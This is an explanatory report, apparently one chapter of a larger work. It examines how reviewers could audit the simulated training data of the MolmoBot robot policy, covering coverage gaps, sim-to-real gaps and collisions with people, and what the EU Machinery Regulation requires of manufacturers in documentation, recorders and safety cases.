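| The fault occurs in | Demonstrations to watch | Viewing time |
|---|---|---|
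| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 hour |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 97 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 970 hours |

The last row slightly overstates how many demonstrations a reviewer would need to watch. A fault that rare would occur in only 17 or 18 of the 1.7 million demonstrations, and a reviewer who never watched the same one twice would need to watch about 276,000.

Knowing where to look saves far more time. Suppose that in 1 of every 1,000 door demonstrations the robot pulls the door into its own base. The revised paper, *MolmoB0T*, reports 79,000 door demonstrations, or 4.5% of the dataset (the earlier version reported 99,300). The reviewer would need about 216 hours to have a 95% chance of seeing such a collision when sampling from the whole dataset, but only 16 hours when sampling just the door demonstrations.

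These calculations assume that the reviewer recognises the fault on sight. Someone who notices it half the time has to watch twice as much, and attention probably declines over 970 hours. Some faults can't be seen in any single recording. In the bookshelf experiment with CUPID, every demonstration was correct, and the problem was how often a white background appeared with a horizontal pull. Someone who tampers with training data, a threat that Li and colleagues survey, could alter only a small share of the demonstrations and leave the policy's ordinary performance intact.

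A script can use the simulator's exact labels to search all 1.7 million demonstrations for any fault the reviewer can define. Watching the demonstrations is mainly useful for finding faults that nobody has thought to define.

### What the generator's rules leave out

Reading the generator seems to get around the problem of scale, because each rule applies to every demonstration made under it. For example, a reviewer can learn from a few settings that all 203,000 RB-Y1 demonstrations vary the starting position of the robot's arms and head but never its torso. If the office's robot starts with its torso raised, that position is missing from the training data.

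The rules show what the generator attempts, but the dataset contains only successful attempts. According to *MolmoB0T*, the scripted planner succeeds about 25% of the time when the RB-Y1 opens drawers and cabinets, and about 80% of the time when the Franka picks up objects. The dataset has 46,600 drawer and cabinet demonstrations, so the generator probably discarded about 140,000 failed attempts.

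Such losses can change what the data cover. Suppose half the cabinets are easy, with a 45% success rate, and half are hard, with a 5% rate. The overall rate is 25%, but the hard cabinets supply only a tenth of the surviving demonstrations. A reviewer reading the code would see that it picks both kinds equally often and could miss this imbalance.

An attempt can fail because of the simulator rather than the planner. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SimuGuard, a tool that records every step of a physics simulation and can replay a run exactly with one setting changed. In one run, a policy placed a can correctly in a basket, and within a single step the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second. The physics engine, PhysX, had wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall by about 2 cm and pushed the two apart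 at once.

The benchmark's own scripted planner had the same trouble. It failed 22 times on this task, and in 16 of those runs the simulator ejected the can. When the researchers replayed the 22 runs with a limit on how fast the engine separates objects, 13 succeeded. A generator that keeps only successes would discard all 22. Thin-walled baskets would then become scarce in the data, and the reason would not be found in the planner's code.

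MolmoBot's generator uses a different engine, MuJoCo, which removes overlaps more gradually. Zhou, Wu and colleagues found such errors in only 2 of 400 runs on one MuJoCo benchmark and 5 of 300 on another, all at low speeds. They did not examine MolmoBot's generator, but their tool can be adapted to other simulations, so a reviewer could use it to check the generator.

Some selection happens before the generator starts. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when Ai2 and its partners prepared the houses, their software tried every door, drawer and cabinet. If one would not move through at least 70% of its range, the software deleted loose objects in its way. This makes the scenes usable, but a robot trained in them will rarely have encountered a door with a parcel behind it. The physical properties also involved judgement, as a language model estimated the objects'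 masses and people tuned the hinges by operating a simulated arm.

The rules for success allow side effects. A receptacle can slide by up to 10 cm and turn by up to 45 degrees. In tasks that place one object next to another, the second object can move by up to 15 cm. A 10 cm shift is unsafe for a plate that stands 5 cm from the edge of a table. The published rules also don't cover the other objects on the table, so a demonstration in which the arm knocks over a glass on its way to a mug would count as a success. The risk is probably greater in the Franka data, because that arm's planner interpolates between poses, while the RB-Y1's planner steers around obstacles. A reviewer could measure these side effects by rerunning a few thousand episodes and logging every object that moved.

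The demonstrations include no deformable objects, so none involves folding a cloth or moving a coat that hangs over a door handle. *MolmoB0T* states that the generator handles only rigid objects and jointed ones, such as drawers, because these can be simulated accurately. But a gap in the data does not always lead to failure. In the bedroom trials, MolmoBot succeeded in all 15 attempts to put various objects on a towel on a bed. It only had to recognise the towel and release an object above it, which is much easier than folding it.

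### Robots around people

MolmoBot's training scenes apparently contain no people, unlike a real office. Neither *MolmoB0T* nor Kim and colleagues mention human figures. Language models furnished some rooms for imaginary occupants, such as a collector of vinyl records, but these occupants affected only the decor. A reviewer could confirm that the scenes contain no people by searching the lists of objects. The scripted planner's phases for opening a door also include no step in which the robot waits for someone to pass.

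In *HARP-Bench*, Zhou, Zong and colleagues (2026) tested robots around animated people in simulation. In 37 task variants, the person might hand over an object, do part of the job, pick up something the robot needed, or work nearby on something else. The researchers tested a planner much like the one that produced MolmoBot's data, but not MolmoBot itself.

Two scripted planners received the exact positions of all objects. One also received the person's position and actions, and it succeeded in 99% of runs without touching anyone. The other, which had no information about the person, succeeded in 48% of runs and collided with the person in 30%. When the person only worked nearby, this second planner still succeeded in 97% of runs, so nearly all its collisions came from the other tasks, where it hit the person in about 40% of runs.

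Four learned policies did much worse at the tasks, although they had trained on 300 demonstrations per task with people present:

| Policy | Success | Runs with a collision | Average closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 19% | 20.7% | 9.5 cm |
| ACT | 10% | 10.2% | 13.3 cm |
| Diffusion Policy | 9% | 17.4% | 12.0 cm |
| SmolVLA | 6% | 21.4% | 10.4 cm |

π0 succeeded about twice as often as ACT and also hit people about twice as often. A safety engineer who compared only success rates would have picked the more dangerous policy. Success and danger do not simply rise together, though, since SmolVLA had both the lowest success rate and the most collisions.

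Zhou, Zong and colleagues also tested simulation-trained ACT policies on a real arm that had to empty a small bin, with 30 trials per condition. When a person did part of the job, a policy trained without people succeeded in 4 trials and one trained with simulated people succeeded in 10, a difference that could be due to chance. When the person picked up or inspected an object the robot needed, both policies failed every time. A generator can therefore include people, but training with scripted figures may not prepare a robot for real people. The benchmark also has no mobile robots, so it offers little evidence about a door that swings towards someone in a corridor.

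### The right-hand door handles

An auditor can easily establish that the demonstrations contain no people, but deciding whether a rare situation will cause trouble is much harder. In the real door trials in *MolmoB0T*, for example, the robot usually missed the handle at doors 1 and 3, and the rarity of right-hand handles in the training data is only one possible reason.

| Door | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
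|---|---|---|---|
| 1, handle on the right | Grasped, then hardware fault | Base collision | Arm reached its joint limits |
| 2, more common handle position | Grasped, then hardware fault | Grasped and opened, despite a hardware fault | Grasped and opened, despite a hardware fault |
| 3, handle on the right | Base collision | Hardware fault on approach | Missed grasp |

If the door made no difference, there would be about a 5% chance that all three attempts at door 2 would be among the four successful grasps. This is weaker evidence for an effect of handle position than the 5% suggests, because there were only three doors, and they also differed in appearance and in the walls around them. If one door were easiest for an unrelated reason, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was also the door with the common handle position.

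The causes of the misses also do not show whether the handle's side contributed to them. The hardware fault at door 3 provides no evidence about handles. The two base collisions and the joint-limit failure could be related to the handle's side, because a robot has to stand and reach differently for a handle on the right, and a policy trained on few such examples might stand in the wrong place.

A count of handle sides would have been a good reason to test right-hand handles before installing the robot, but it would not have predicted the result, because the reviewer had no threshold for how many demonstrations are enough. If one door in ten had its handle on the right, the dataset would still include 7,900 such demonstrations, which is a lot by the standards of real-robot data, and the reviewer would have no basis for predicting one grasp in six.

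Another problem with counting after a failure is that a reviewer who checks enough features will almost always find a rare one. Suppose the reviewer checks 20 unrelated features of doors, such as handle height, colour and hinge side, and each has a rare value found in a tenth of the training doors. The chance that a door has at least one rare value is $1-0.9^{20}$, or 88%. The reviewer could therefore blame a rare feature for most failures, even though most of the doors that the robot opened would have one too.

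A count is better used to decide what to test. MolmoBot's door policy opened 77.7% of doors in simulation. If a tenth of those doors had their handles on the right and the policy opened only 30% of them, opening 83% of the others would still produce that average, so the weakness could easily go unnoticed. Running 500 simulated trials for each handle side would reveal a gap even a fifth as large, and hardware faults couldn't affect the results.

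Those runs would not fully explain the results at the real doors, where the robot opened two of nine, compared with more than three-quarters in simulation. The handles may not account for the whole shortfall. Even at door 2, the robot had a hardware fault in every trial, and for safety the researchers ran the policy with longer time steps than in simulation.

### Counting environments and objects

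Ai2 has tested whether some of the dataset's most impressive counts matter. For *MolmoB0T*, the researchers built special datasets of up to 50,000 demonstrations of a single task, picking up an object. They trained a new policy on each dataset for 24,000 steps, then tested it in simulation and in 30 real-world trials, five with each of six objects.

One experiment varied the number of demonstrations, from 10,000 to 25,000 to 50,000, while keeping the range of environments and objects the same. The policies improved steadily, most clearly on the real robot. A second experiment fixed the number of demonstrations at 50,000 and varied the number of object classes from 10 to 100. More classes helped in simulation, but performance on the real robot soon levelled off. Varying the number of environments, again with 50,000 demonstrations, had little effect in simulation or on the real robot.

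The experiment gives little reason to think that most of the dataset's 94,200 environments made the robot better at picking things up. The dataset has about 167 times as many environments as DROID, which has 564, but that comparison may overstate how much the added variety helps. *MolmoB0T* offers two possible reasons why more environments might not help. Each simulated house has several rooms, so even a small number of houses provides many backgrounds. The policy's image encoder had also already learned from a huge variety of images, which might make additional scenery redundant.

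Environments may still matter, because thirty trials are too few to detect modest differences. A policy that succeeds in 15 trials out of 30 could have a true success rate anywhere from 33% to 67%. Picking up an object also depends little on the room. Opening a door depends on the wall beside it, the direction of the hinge and the robot's room to move, but Ai2 did not repeat the experiment for doors.

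An accurate coverage report could therefore still mislead the office about which gaps matter. The reviewer needs to know how performance changes when a count changes, and measuring that requires training runs.

### Better in simulation, worse on the robot

Simulated tests can include thousands of runs, compared with thirty in real trials, but the policy that does better in simulation does not always work better on a real robot. *MolmoB0T* compares several policies on simulated picking, with the outside camera in its usual place, and on 30 real pick-and-place trials in the kitchen.

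| Policy | Main robot training data | Simulated picking | Real kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-DROID | Real | 13.5% | 20.0% |
| π0.5-DROID | Real | 18.1% | 63.3% |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 | Simulated | 66.2% | 53.3% |
| MolmoBot-SPOC | Simulated | 70.4% | 36.6% |
| MolmoBot, current images only | Simulated | 92.2% | 86.6% |
| MolmoBot | Simulated | 93.5% | 70.0% |

MolmoBot-SPOC led π0.5 by 52 percentage points in simulation and trailed it by 27 in the kitchen. The kitchen task was harder because the real robot also had to put the object down in the right place. This could explain why MolmoBot-SPOC's score fell, but not why π0.5's more than tripled. With 30 trials each, the size of the gap in the kitchen is uncertain, but MolmoBot-SPOC's lead in simulation clearly did not carry over.

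The simulation-trained policies had an advantage in the simulated test because they had learned from the same simulator's physics and image style. Genesis AI's *The Role of Simulation in Scalable Robotics* explains that the company keeps simulated data out of its early training because, when training and testing share a simulator, a higher score may mean a better policy or only "a tighter fit to the simulator dynamics".

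Scores also fell when Ai2 tested its policies in other simulated worlds. The single-image version of MolmoBot put LIBERO's groceries in a basket in only 8% of runs, and in 36.6% when nothing else was on the table. *MolmoB0T* argues that such benchmarks mostly measure familiarity with their particular objects and scenes. The same criticism could apply to Ai2's own simulated tests, although those use a much wider range of objects and houses that the policies had not seen in training.

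Other researchers have found close agreement between simulation and reality. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between picking scores in the MolmoSpaces benchmark and results from 752 real trials elsewhere. The policies included the π family, which were trained mainly on data from real robots. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) reports that five policies ranked in the same order in simulation and on a real arm, which has a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance. None of the five had been trained on real data from the test setup, and all scored higher in simulation than on the real arm.

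These results and the kitchen reversal may be compatible. A simulator could rank policies fairly when none of them trained in it, or when all of them did, and still favour those that trained in it when only some did. An adopter choosing between MolmoBot and π0.5 would be making that mixed comparison.

Later tests of MolmoAct 2, which learned mainly from real robots, fit this idea only partly. *OmniAct* (2026) reports 63.0% for MolmoBot on a recent version of the MolmoSpaces benchmark and less than 30% for π0.5 and MolmoAct 2. On real robots, however, Fang and colleagues report 87.1% for MolmoAct 2, with MolmoBot second, 38.7% behind. The two sets of tests used different tasks and scoring, and MolmoAct 2 also did better than every policy Fang and colleagues compared it with in their own simulated tests. Whether the ranking reverses between simulation and real robots therefore depends on which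 simulated tests a reviewer trusts.

A simulated test can also miss a difference between two versions of the same policy. Ai2 trained one version to output absolute commands, which give the angle each joint should reach, and another to output relative commands, which give the change from its current angle. The two scored about the same in simulation, but the absolute version did much better on the real Franka. *MolmoB0T* does not explain the gap. Perhaps the real arm follows commands less exactly than the simulated one. If a joint stops half a degree short and the next relative command starts from there, the error can build up, while an absolute command still gives the intended angle.

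This matters for the office because the RB-Y1 policies, including the one that opens doors, send relative commands to the arms. Ai2 reports no comparison of relative and absolute commands on that robot, so it is unknown whether absolute commands would have helped at the three doors. A reviewer would not have discovered this possibility by counting handles, and would probably have dismissed it if relying on simulated trials.

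### Editing the generator to fill a gap

Changing the generator is the best answer to all these difficulties. If right-hand handles are rare, a developer can produce more of them and retrain the policy. Ai2 released the generator partly for this purpose, and says the bottleneck in robotics is moving from data collection to "designing better virtual worlds".

*MolmoB0T* puts the cost of a simulated demonstration at one to two cents, so 50,000 new ones would cost $500 to $1,000, or perhaps twice that for doors, which take longer than most tasks. Recording 50,000 real door openings of the same length would take about 270 hours of robot time, or roughly 800 hours of work including mistakes and resets. Few companies could find thousands of different doors to record, though many could afford the labour.

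A reviewer with a generator can also test whether the data cause a policy's failures. The reviewer could create one dataset in which nearly all handles are on the left and another of the same size with an even split, train a policy on each, and run both policies on both kinds of door. If only the second policy can open doors with right-hand handles, the data are very likely the reason, provided that repeated training runs give the same result. Data attribution only estimates such effects. Ai2's picking experiments followed this design. Each of their policies would have taken about 300 GPU-hours to train, by the same rule of thumb that gives about 7,000 for the main MolmoBot policy.

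But the experiment would explain only the behaviour of new policies trained briefly on a single task, while the office's robot runs the released weights. The cause might be the same, but the reviewer would have to assume so or pay for a full retraining. A result in simulation might also not hold outside it, as happened with the number of object classes. If the developer retrained the office's policy, the new weights would need new door trials.

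Some gaps are harder to fill than others. Changing the side of a handle is a small edit, but adding a coat that hangs over it would take a good cloth simulation, and adding people would take assumptions about how they move and react. A developer can also fill only the gaps that someone has found. The reviewer found out about the right-hand handles because a robot had trouble with them, and finding a gap involving people that way could get someone hurt.

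Ai2's *ToyBlocks*, released in November 2026, simulates a much smaller world with one robot arm, a table and some blocks with letters and pictures on their faces. The software automatically generates tasks and demonstrations, including stacking, pushing and flipping. Researchers can, for instance, add more flipping demonstrations, retrain a policy, and test it on tasks they kept out of training. Ai2 wants them to be able to trace a failure to its cause.

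The design has four requirements: realistic physics and appearance, automatic generation at scale, tasks that need both reasoning and dexterity, and broad coverage of what is possible in the domain. Ai2, which developed MolmoBot's generator, says that meeting all four is infeasible in open-ended domains, such as homes and offices, because they involve too many objects and interactions. It thus accepts that no generator for these domains can currently be realistic and also cover nearly everything.

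ToyBlocks could still be useful for testing the audit methods. One team could leave a gap in the training data, such as blocks of a certain size that never need flipping, and give the data, generator and weights to reviewers who don't know about the gap. The team could then measure how often counting, reading the generator or running simulated tests led the reviewers to the gap, and how often the reviewers blamed something else.

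## What the EU Machinery Regulation makes a manufacturer document and record

Ai2 published MolmoBot's data and generator by choice. From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will require manufacturers of robots for the European market to keep a file of evidence that each model is safe, whether or not they publish anything. The regulation replaces a directive from 2006 and also applies to a company that builds a robot for its own use. It exempts machines specially built for research and temporary use in laboratories, but it would cover the office's door robot.

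### Safety functions and outside assessors

Most manufacturers will assess their own machines. They identify the hazards, reduce the risks, write the technical file and sign a declaration of conformity. For six categories of product, a notified body (an independent assessor approved by a member state) must also take part. Two of the six involve "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers systems built into a machine.

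The manufacturer can choose among three procedures. In the first, the notified body examines the design, and the manufacturer then checks that each unit matches it. In the second, the notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system. In the third, it examines every machine individually. If the learning system is built into a robot, the duty covers only that system.

The European Union defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure against a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. Stopping a robot's arm when a person comes near is a safety function, but opening a door is not, even though the robot could hurt someone while doing it.

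### The file and the records

| What the manufacturer must provide for | Which machines | Kept for | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical file, with risk assessment and test reports | All | At least 10 years | National authorities, and the notified body if there is one |
| Source code or programming logic of safety-related software | All with such software | As part of the file | National authorities, if they need it to check compliance |
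| Log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after sale | All | 5 years after the upload | National authorities |
| Data on the decisions of software-based safety systems | Those with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy | 1 year after collection | National authorities |
| Instructions and declaration of conformity | All | At least 10 years, if digital | The buyer |

An authority must give reasons when it requests the code, the log or the decision data. If an autonomous machine's safety-related operations depend on sensor data, the file must also describe, "where appropriate", the system's capabilities and limitations, as well as the data, development, testing and validation processes used.

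These rules suit conventional software better than learned policies. The European Union defines source code as the installed software in a form "unambiguous and understandable to humans", and a file of four billion weights does not fit that definition. An authority could argue that weights are "programming logic", a term the Regulation leaves undefined. If that argument failed, the authority might receive only the code that loads and runs the network, which would explain little about why a robot missed a handle. Authorities can also demand any other information necessary to demonstrate conformity, but a manufacturer could dispute whether the training data are necessary.

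Another rule, more useful to an investigator, requires the machine to collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. In the office, that evidence could reveal a wrong scaling file, but it might not show that a wrist camera had been remounted.

### Policies frozen after training

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, describes two readings. The narrow reading covers only systems that keep learning in use, while the broad one covers any system that learned its behaviour from data, even if its weights are now fixed. MolmoBot and π0.5 stop learning before anyone installs them, so only the broad reading would cover them.

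Intertek favours the broad reading because a trained network can be unpredictable whether or not it is still learning. The company sells AI assurance, so this reading would bring it customers, but Intertek is right about the risk. The policies that failed when researchers moved a camera or a bottle all had fixed weights.

The wording supports the narrow reading more than Intertek acknowledges. The regulation requires the risk assessment to cover hazards that could arise during the machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour. It also restricts changes that the machine makes to its own settings during a "learning phase". Both rules seem to be written for machines that change after they leave the factory. But Intertek points out that few AI systems keep learning in use, so the narrow reading would leave out most of the learned safety systems that manufacturers install.

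Even under the narrow reading, manufacturers would sometimes still need an outside assessor, called a notified body. Devices that detect people are on a second list of products, and their manufacturers can do without a notified body only if they follow harmonised standards (officially recognised European technical standards) that cover all the relevant requirements. But a frozen network that detected people could fall outside both lists if it was built into a robot and not sold separately.

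### A policy behind a conventional safety system

A manufacturer can also design the robot so that most of these duties don't apply. Suppose the supplier fits the door robot with a laser scanner and a simple controller that stops the motors when anyone comes within a metre. The scanner and controller perform the safety function, and the policy only moves the robot. The policy would probably not need an outside assessor or a record of its decisions, even if it kept learning in use.

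This is often good engineering, because a scanner is much easier to test than a policy. But a scanner protects only the people it can detect. As the robot pulls the door open, someone behind it could be hidden from the scanner and get trapped against the wall. The manufacturer must still address that risk, because errors in any part of the control system must not lead to hazardous situations. But it would do its own risk assessment, and after an injury the mandatory records might show only that the scanner had worked correctly.

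### Machinery leaves the AI Act's high-risk rules

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, would have required more. As passed in 2024, it classed AI in a product as high-risk if the AI was a safety component, or was itself the product, and product law required an outside assessment. The developer of a high-risk system would have had three relevant duties:

- **Training data:** use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, record their origin and preparation, and look for gaps.
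- **Documentation:** describe the training methods and the datasets' origin, scope and main characteristics, and include dated test reports.
- **Logs:** build the system to record events automatically throughout its life, and keep the logs under the developer's control for at least six months.

For example, the supplier of a learned person detector would have had to consider whether its training images included people in wheelchairs or people carrying boxes.

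These rules never took effect for machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, exempted machinery from their direct application on 27 July 2026. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect both the AI Act's technical requirements, including those on data, documentation and logging, and its rules on quality management, log retention, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

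Lawmakers justified the change by saying that the two laws could overlap and that AI in machinery needed simpler rules. Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) reports that parts of the machinery industry had lobbied for less compliance work. The industry has a point, because one law with one assessment is easier to follow than two.

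Ståhl and Romani, who write for the European Trade Union Confederation, oppose the change. They imagine a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a worker, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They argue that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplicate paperwork, and that nobody knows how fully the Commission will carry over the Act's safeguards. Technical standards can help in the meantime, but they cannot create protections that are missing from the law.

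The delay is less serious than they suggest, since the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's rules for other products to August 2028. Ståhl and Romani also go too far when they write that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. An emergency brake performs a safety function, so if theirs counted as self-evolving, the manufacturer would have to enable a record of its decisions, kept for a year instead of the AI Act's six months. But the Regulation would not give the driver a right to see that record. Their objection is strongest on training data, for which the Machinery Regulation requires at most a description.

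The AI Act also gives authorities full access to the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems. That provision is not among those the European Union told the Commission to carry over. Losing this access could matter more to an auditor than the delay. If a frozen policy needs no outside assessment, which is disputed, it may not count as high-risk, in which case the new requirements would not apply to it.

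Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers who follow the AI Act's harmonised standards will be presumed to comply. But the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

### What a recorder on the robot must store

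The Regulation does not specify which data about a safety decision the machine must record. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka had already argued that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder to continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal data. In 2022, they and two colleagues published a draft open standard for such recorders in social robots, which covers sensors, actuators and control decisions.

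A learned policy has no written rules for a recorder to log, so the recorder needs to store enough for an investigator to run the policy again on the same inputs. For the missed door handle, that would include:

- the images, joint positions and instruction, exactly as the network received them;
- the random numbers from which a policy such as MolmoBot computes its movements;
- the file hash of the weights and the settings in use, with a copy of each version kept elsewhere;
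- the movements the network predicted, the commands sent to the motors, and the positions and forces measured;
- the state of the safety system and any action by a person, all timed by the same clock.

If the predicted movement ended at the handle but the gripper stopped short, the fault is probably in the controller or the calibration. If the prediction was wrong, the investigator can replay the moment with altered inputs. Both checks require a log that records more than "grasp failed".

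Storage is not a serious obstacle. If the network receives a 224-by-224-pixel image in three colours from each of three cameras twice a second, the uncompressed images take up about 0.9 megabytes per second. That adds up to 26 gigabytes in an eight-hour day and 6.5 terabytes in a year of 250 working days. Each version of a policy with four billion weights, at two bytes per weight, adds 8 gigabytes.

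Privacy is a harder problem, because the recorder would film everyone who used the corridor. It could overwrite its images after a few hours unless someone reported an incident, but it would lose evidence of any problem that people noticed later than that. Even with a complete recording, an investigator would need the training data to trace the behaviour to particular demonstrations.

### A safety case for a driving model

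A manufacturer still has to turn its tests and records into an argument that the robot is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. It consists of claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. The Machinery Regulation does not require a document in this form, but the technical file contains much of the same material.

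*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents an example for SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives a simulated car and takes instructions from its user. The Machinery Regulation does not cover cars, but a robot that obeys spoken instructions poses a similar problem.

They began with a hazard analysis that listed five functions, such as reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, such as overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection. For each situation, they considered what would happen if a function failed, and rated how severe, likely and controllable the result would be. Such an analysis normally leaves out instructions that the car should follow, but they listed these too, because a car that refused every instruction would be useless even though it avoided many hazards.

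The safety case is a diagram. Its top claim is that SimLingo is safe enough to use. Notes beside this claim state its conditions: the model runs in the CARLA driving simulator, a camera is its only sensor, and other road users behave randomly. Narrower claims appear below it, including that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. Yu and colleagues divide these further by situation until each is specific enough to support with evidence.

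They report no test results, so the example shows how to organise the argument but does not establish that SimLingo is safe, even in the simulator. The format still helps a reviewer, who can go through the lowest claims and ask for the evidence behind each one. A safety case for the door robot might include these:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops when someone comes within a metre | Stopping tests of the scanner and controller | Does not cover people hidden behind the door |
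| It hits someone in at most 1 of 1,000 openings | About 3,000 openings without a collision | Covers only the conditions tested |
| It rejects dangerous instructions | Trials with such instructions | π0.5 did a task in 29 of 30 runs when told not to |
| It runs the weights that the supplier tested | Matching file hashes | Does not show how the supplier made the weights |

Lee and colleagues explain that such a case is harder to maintain for AI because developers may discover new abilities and failures after training, and an outside supplier may update the model without the system owner's control. In conventional engineering, the argument largely holds until the next design change.

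If the office fine-tuned its policy, the second and third claims would need new evidence, but the law might not require anyone to produce it. Under EU rules, a company that changes a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties only if the change is a "substantial modification". This means that the original manufacturer did not plan the change, that the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that it makes certain further safeguards necessary, such as a new protective device that requires changes to the existing safety control system. Much fine-tuning would not meet all these conditions.

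### Who can see the evidence

The Regulation gives the public no access to the technical file or the records. Notified bodies must keep what they learn secret, except from national authorities. The one-year and five-year records are "exclusively" for demonstrating conformity to those authorities. The buyer receives the instructions and the declaration of conformity, so the office's safety engineer has no right under the Regulation to find out how high the handles were in the training data. From 2028, the new AI requirements might give buyers of some machines limited information about training data, because the AI Act's technical requirements include a rule on instructions for users.

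With a public release, the engineer could count the handles without asking anyone. Outsiders could also check the supplier's description of its data against the data itself, and continue examining the data after the assessor had issued a certificate.

A release can also help with legal compliance. A company that fits a downloaded policy to a robot arm and uses the robot in its own business counts as the manufacturer, so it has to write the technical file. If the file needs a description of the training data, the company could base it on Ai2's release for MolmoBot, but for π0.5 it would depend largely on what Physical Intelligence chose to disclose. In either case, the company would still have to test the finished robot and set up its records.
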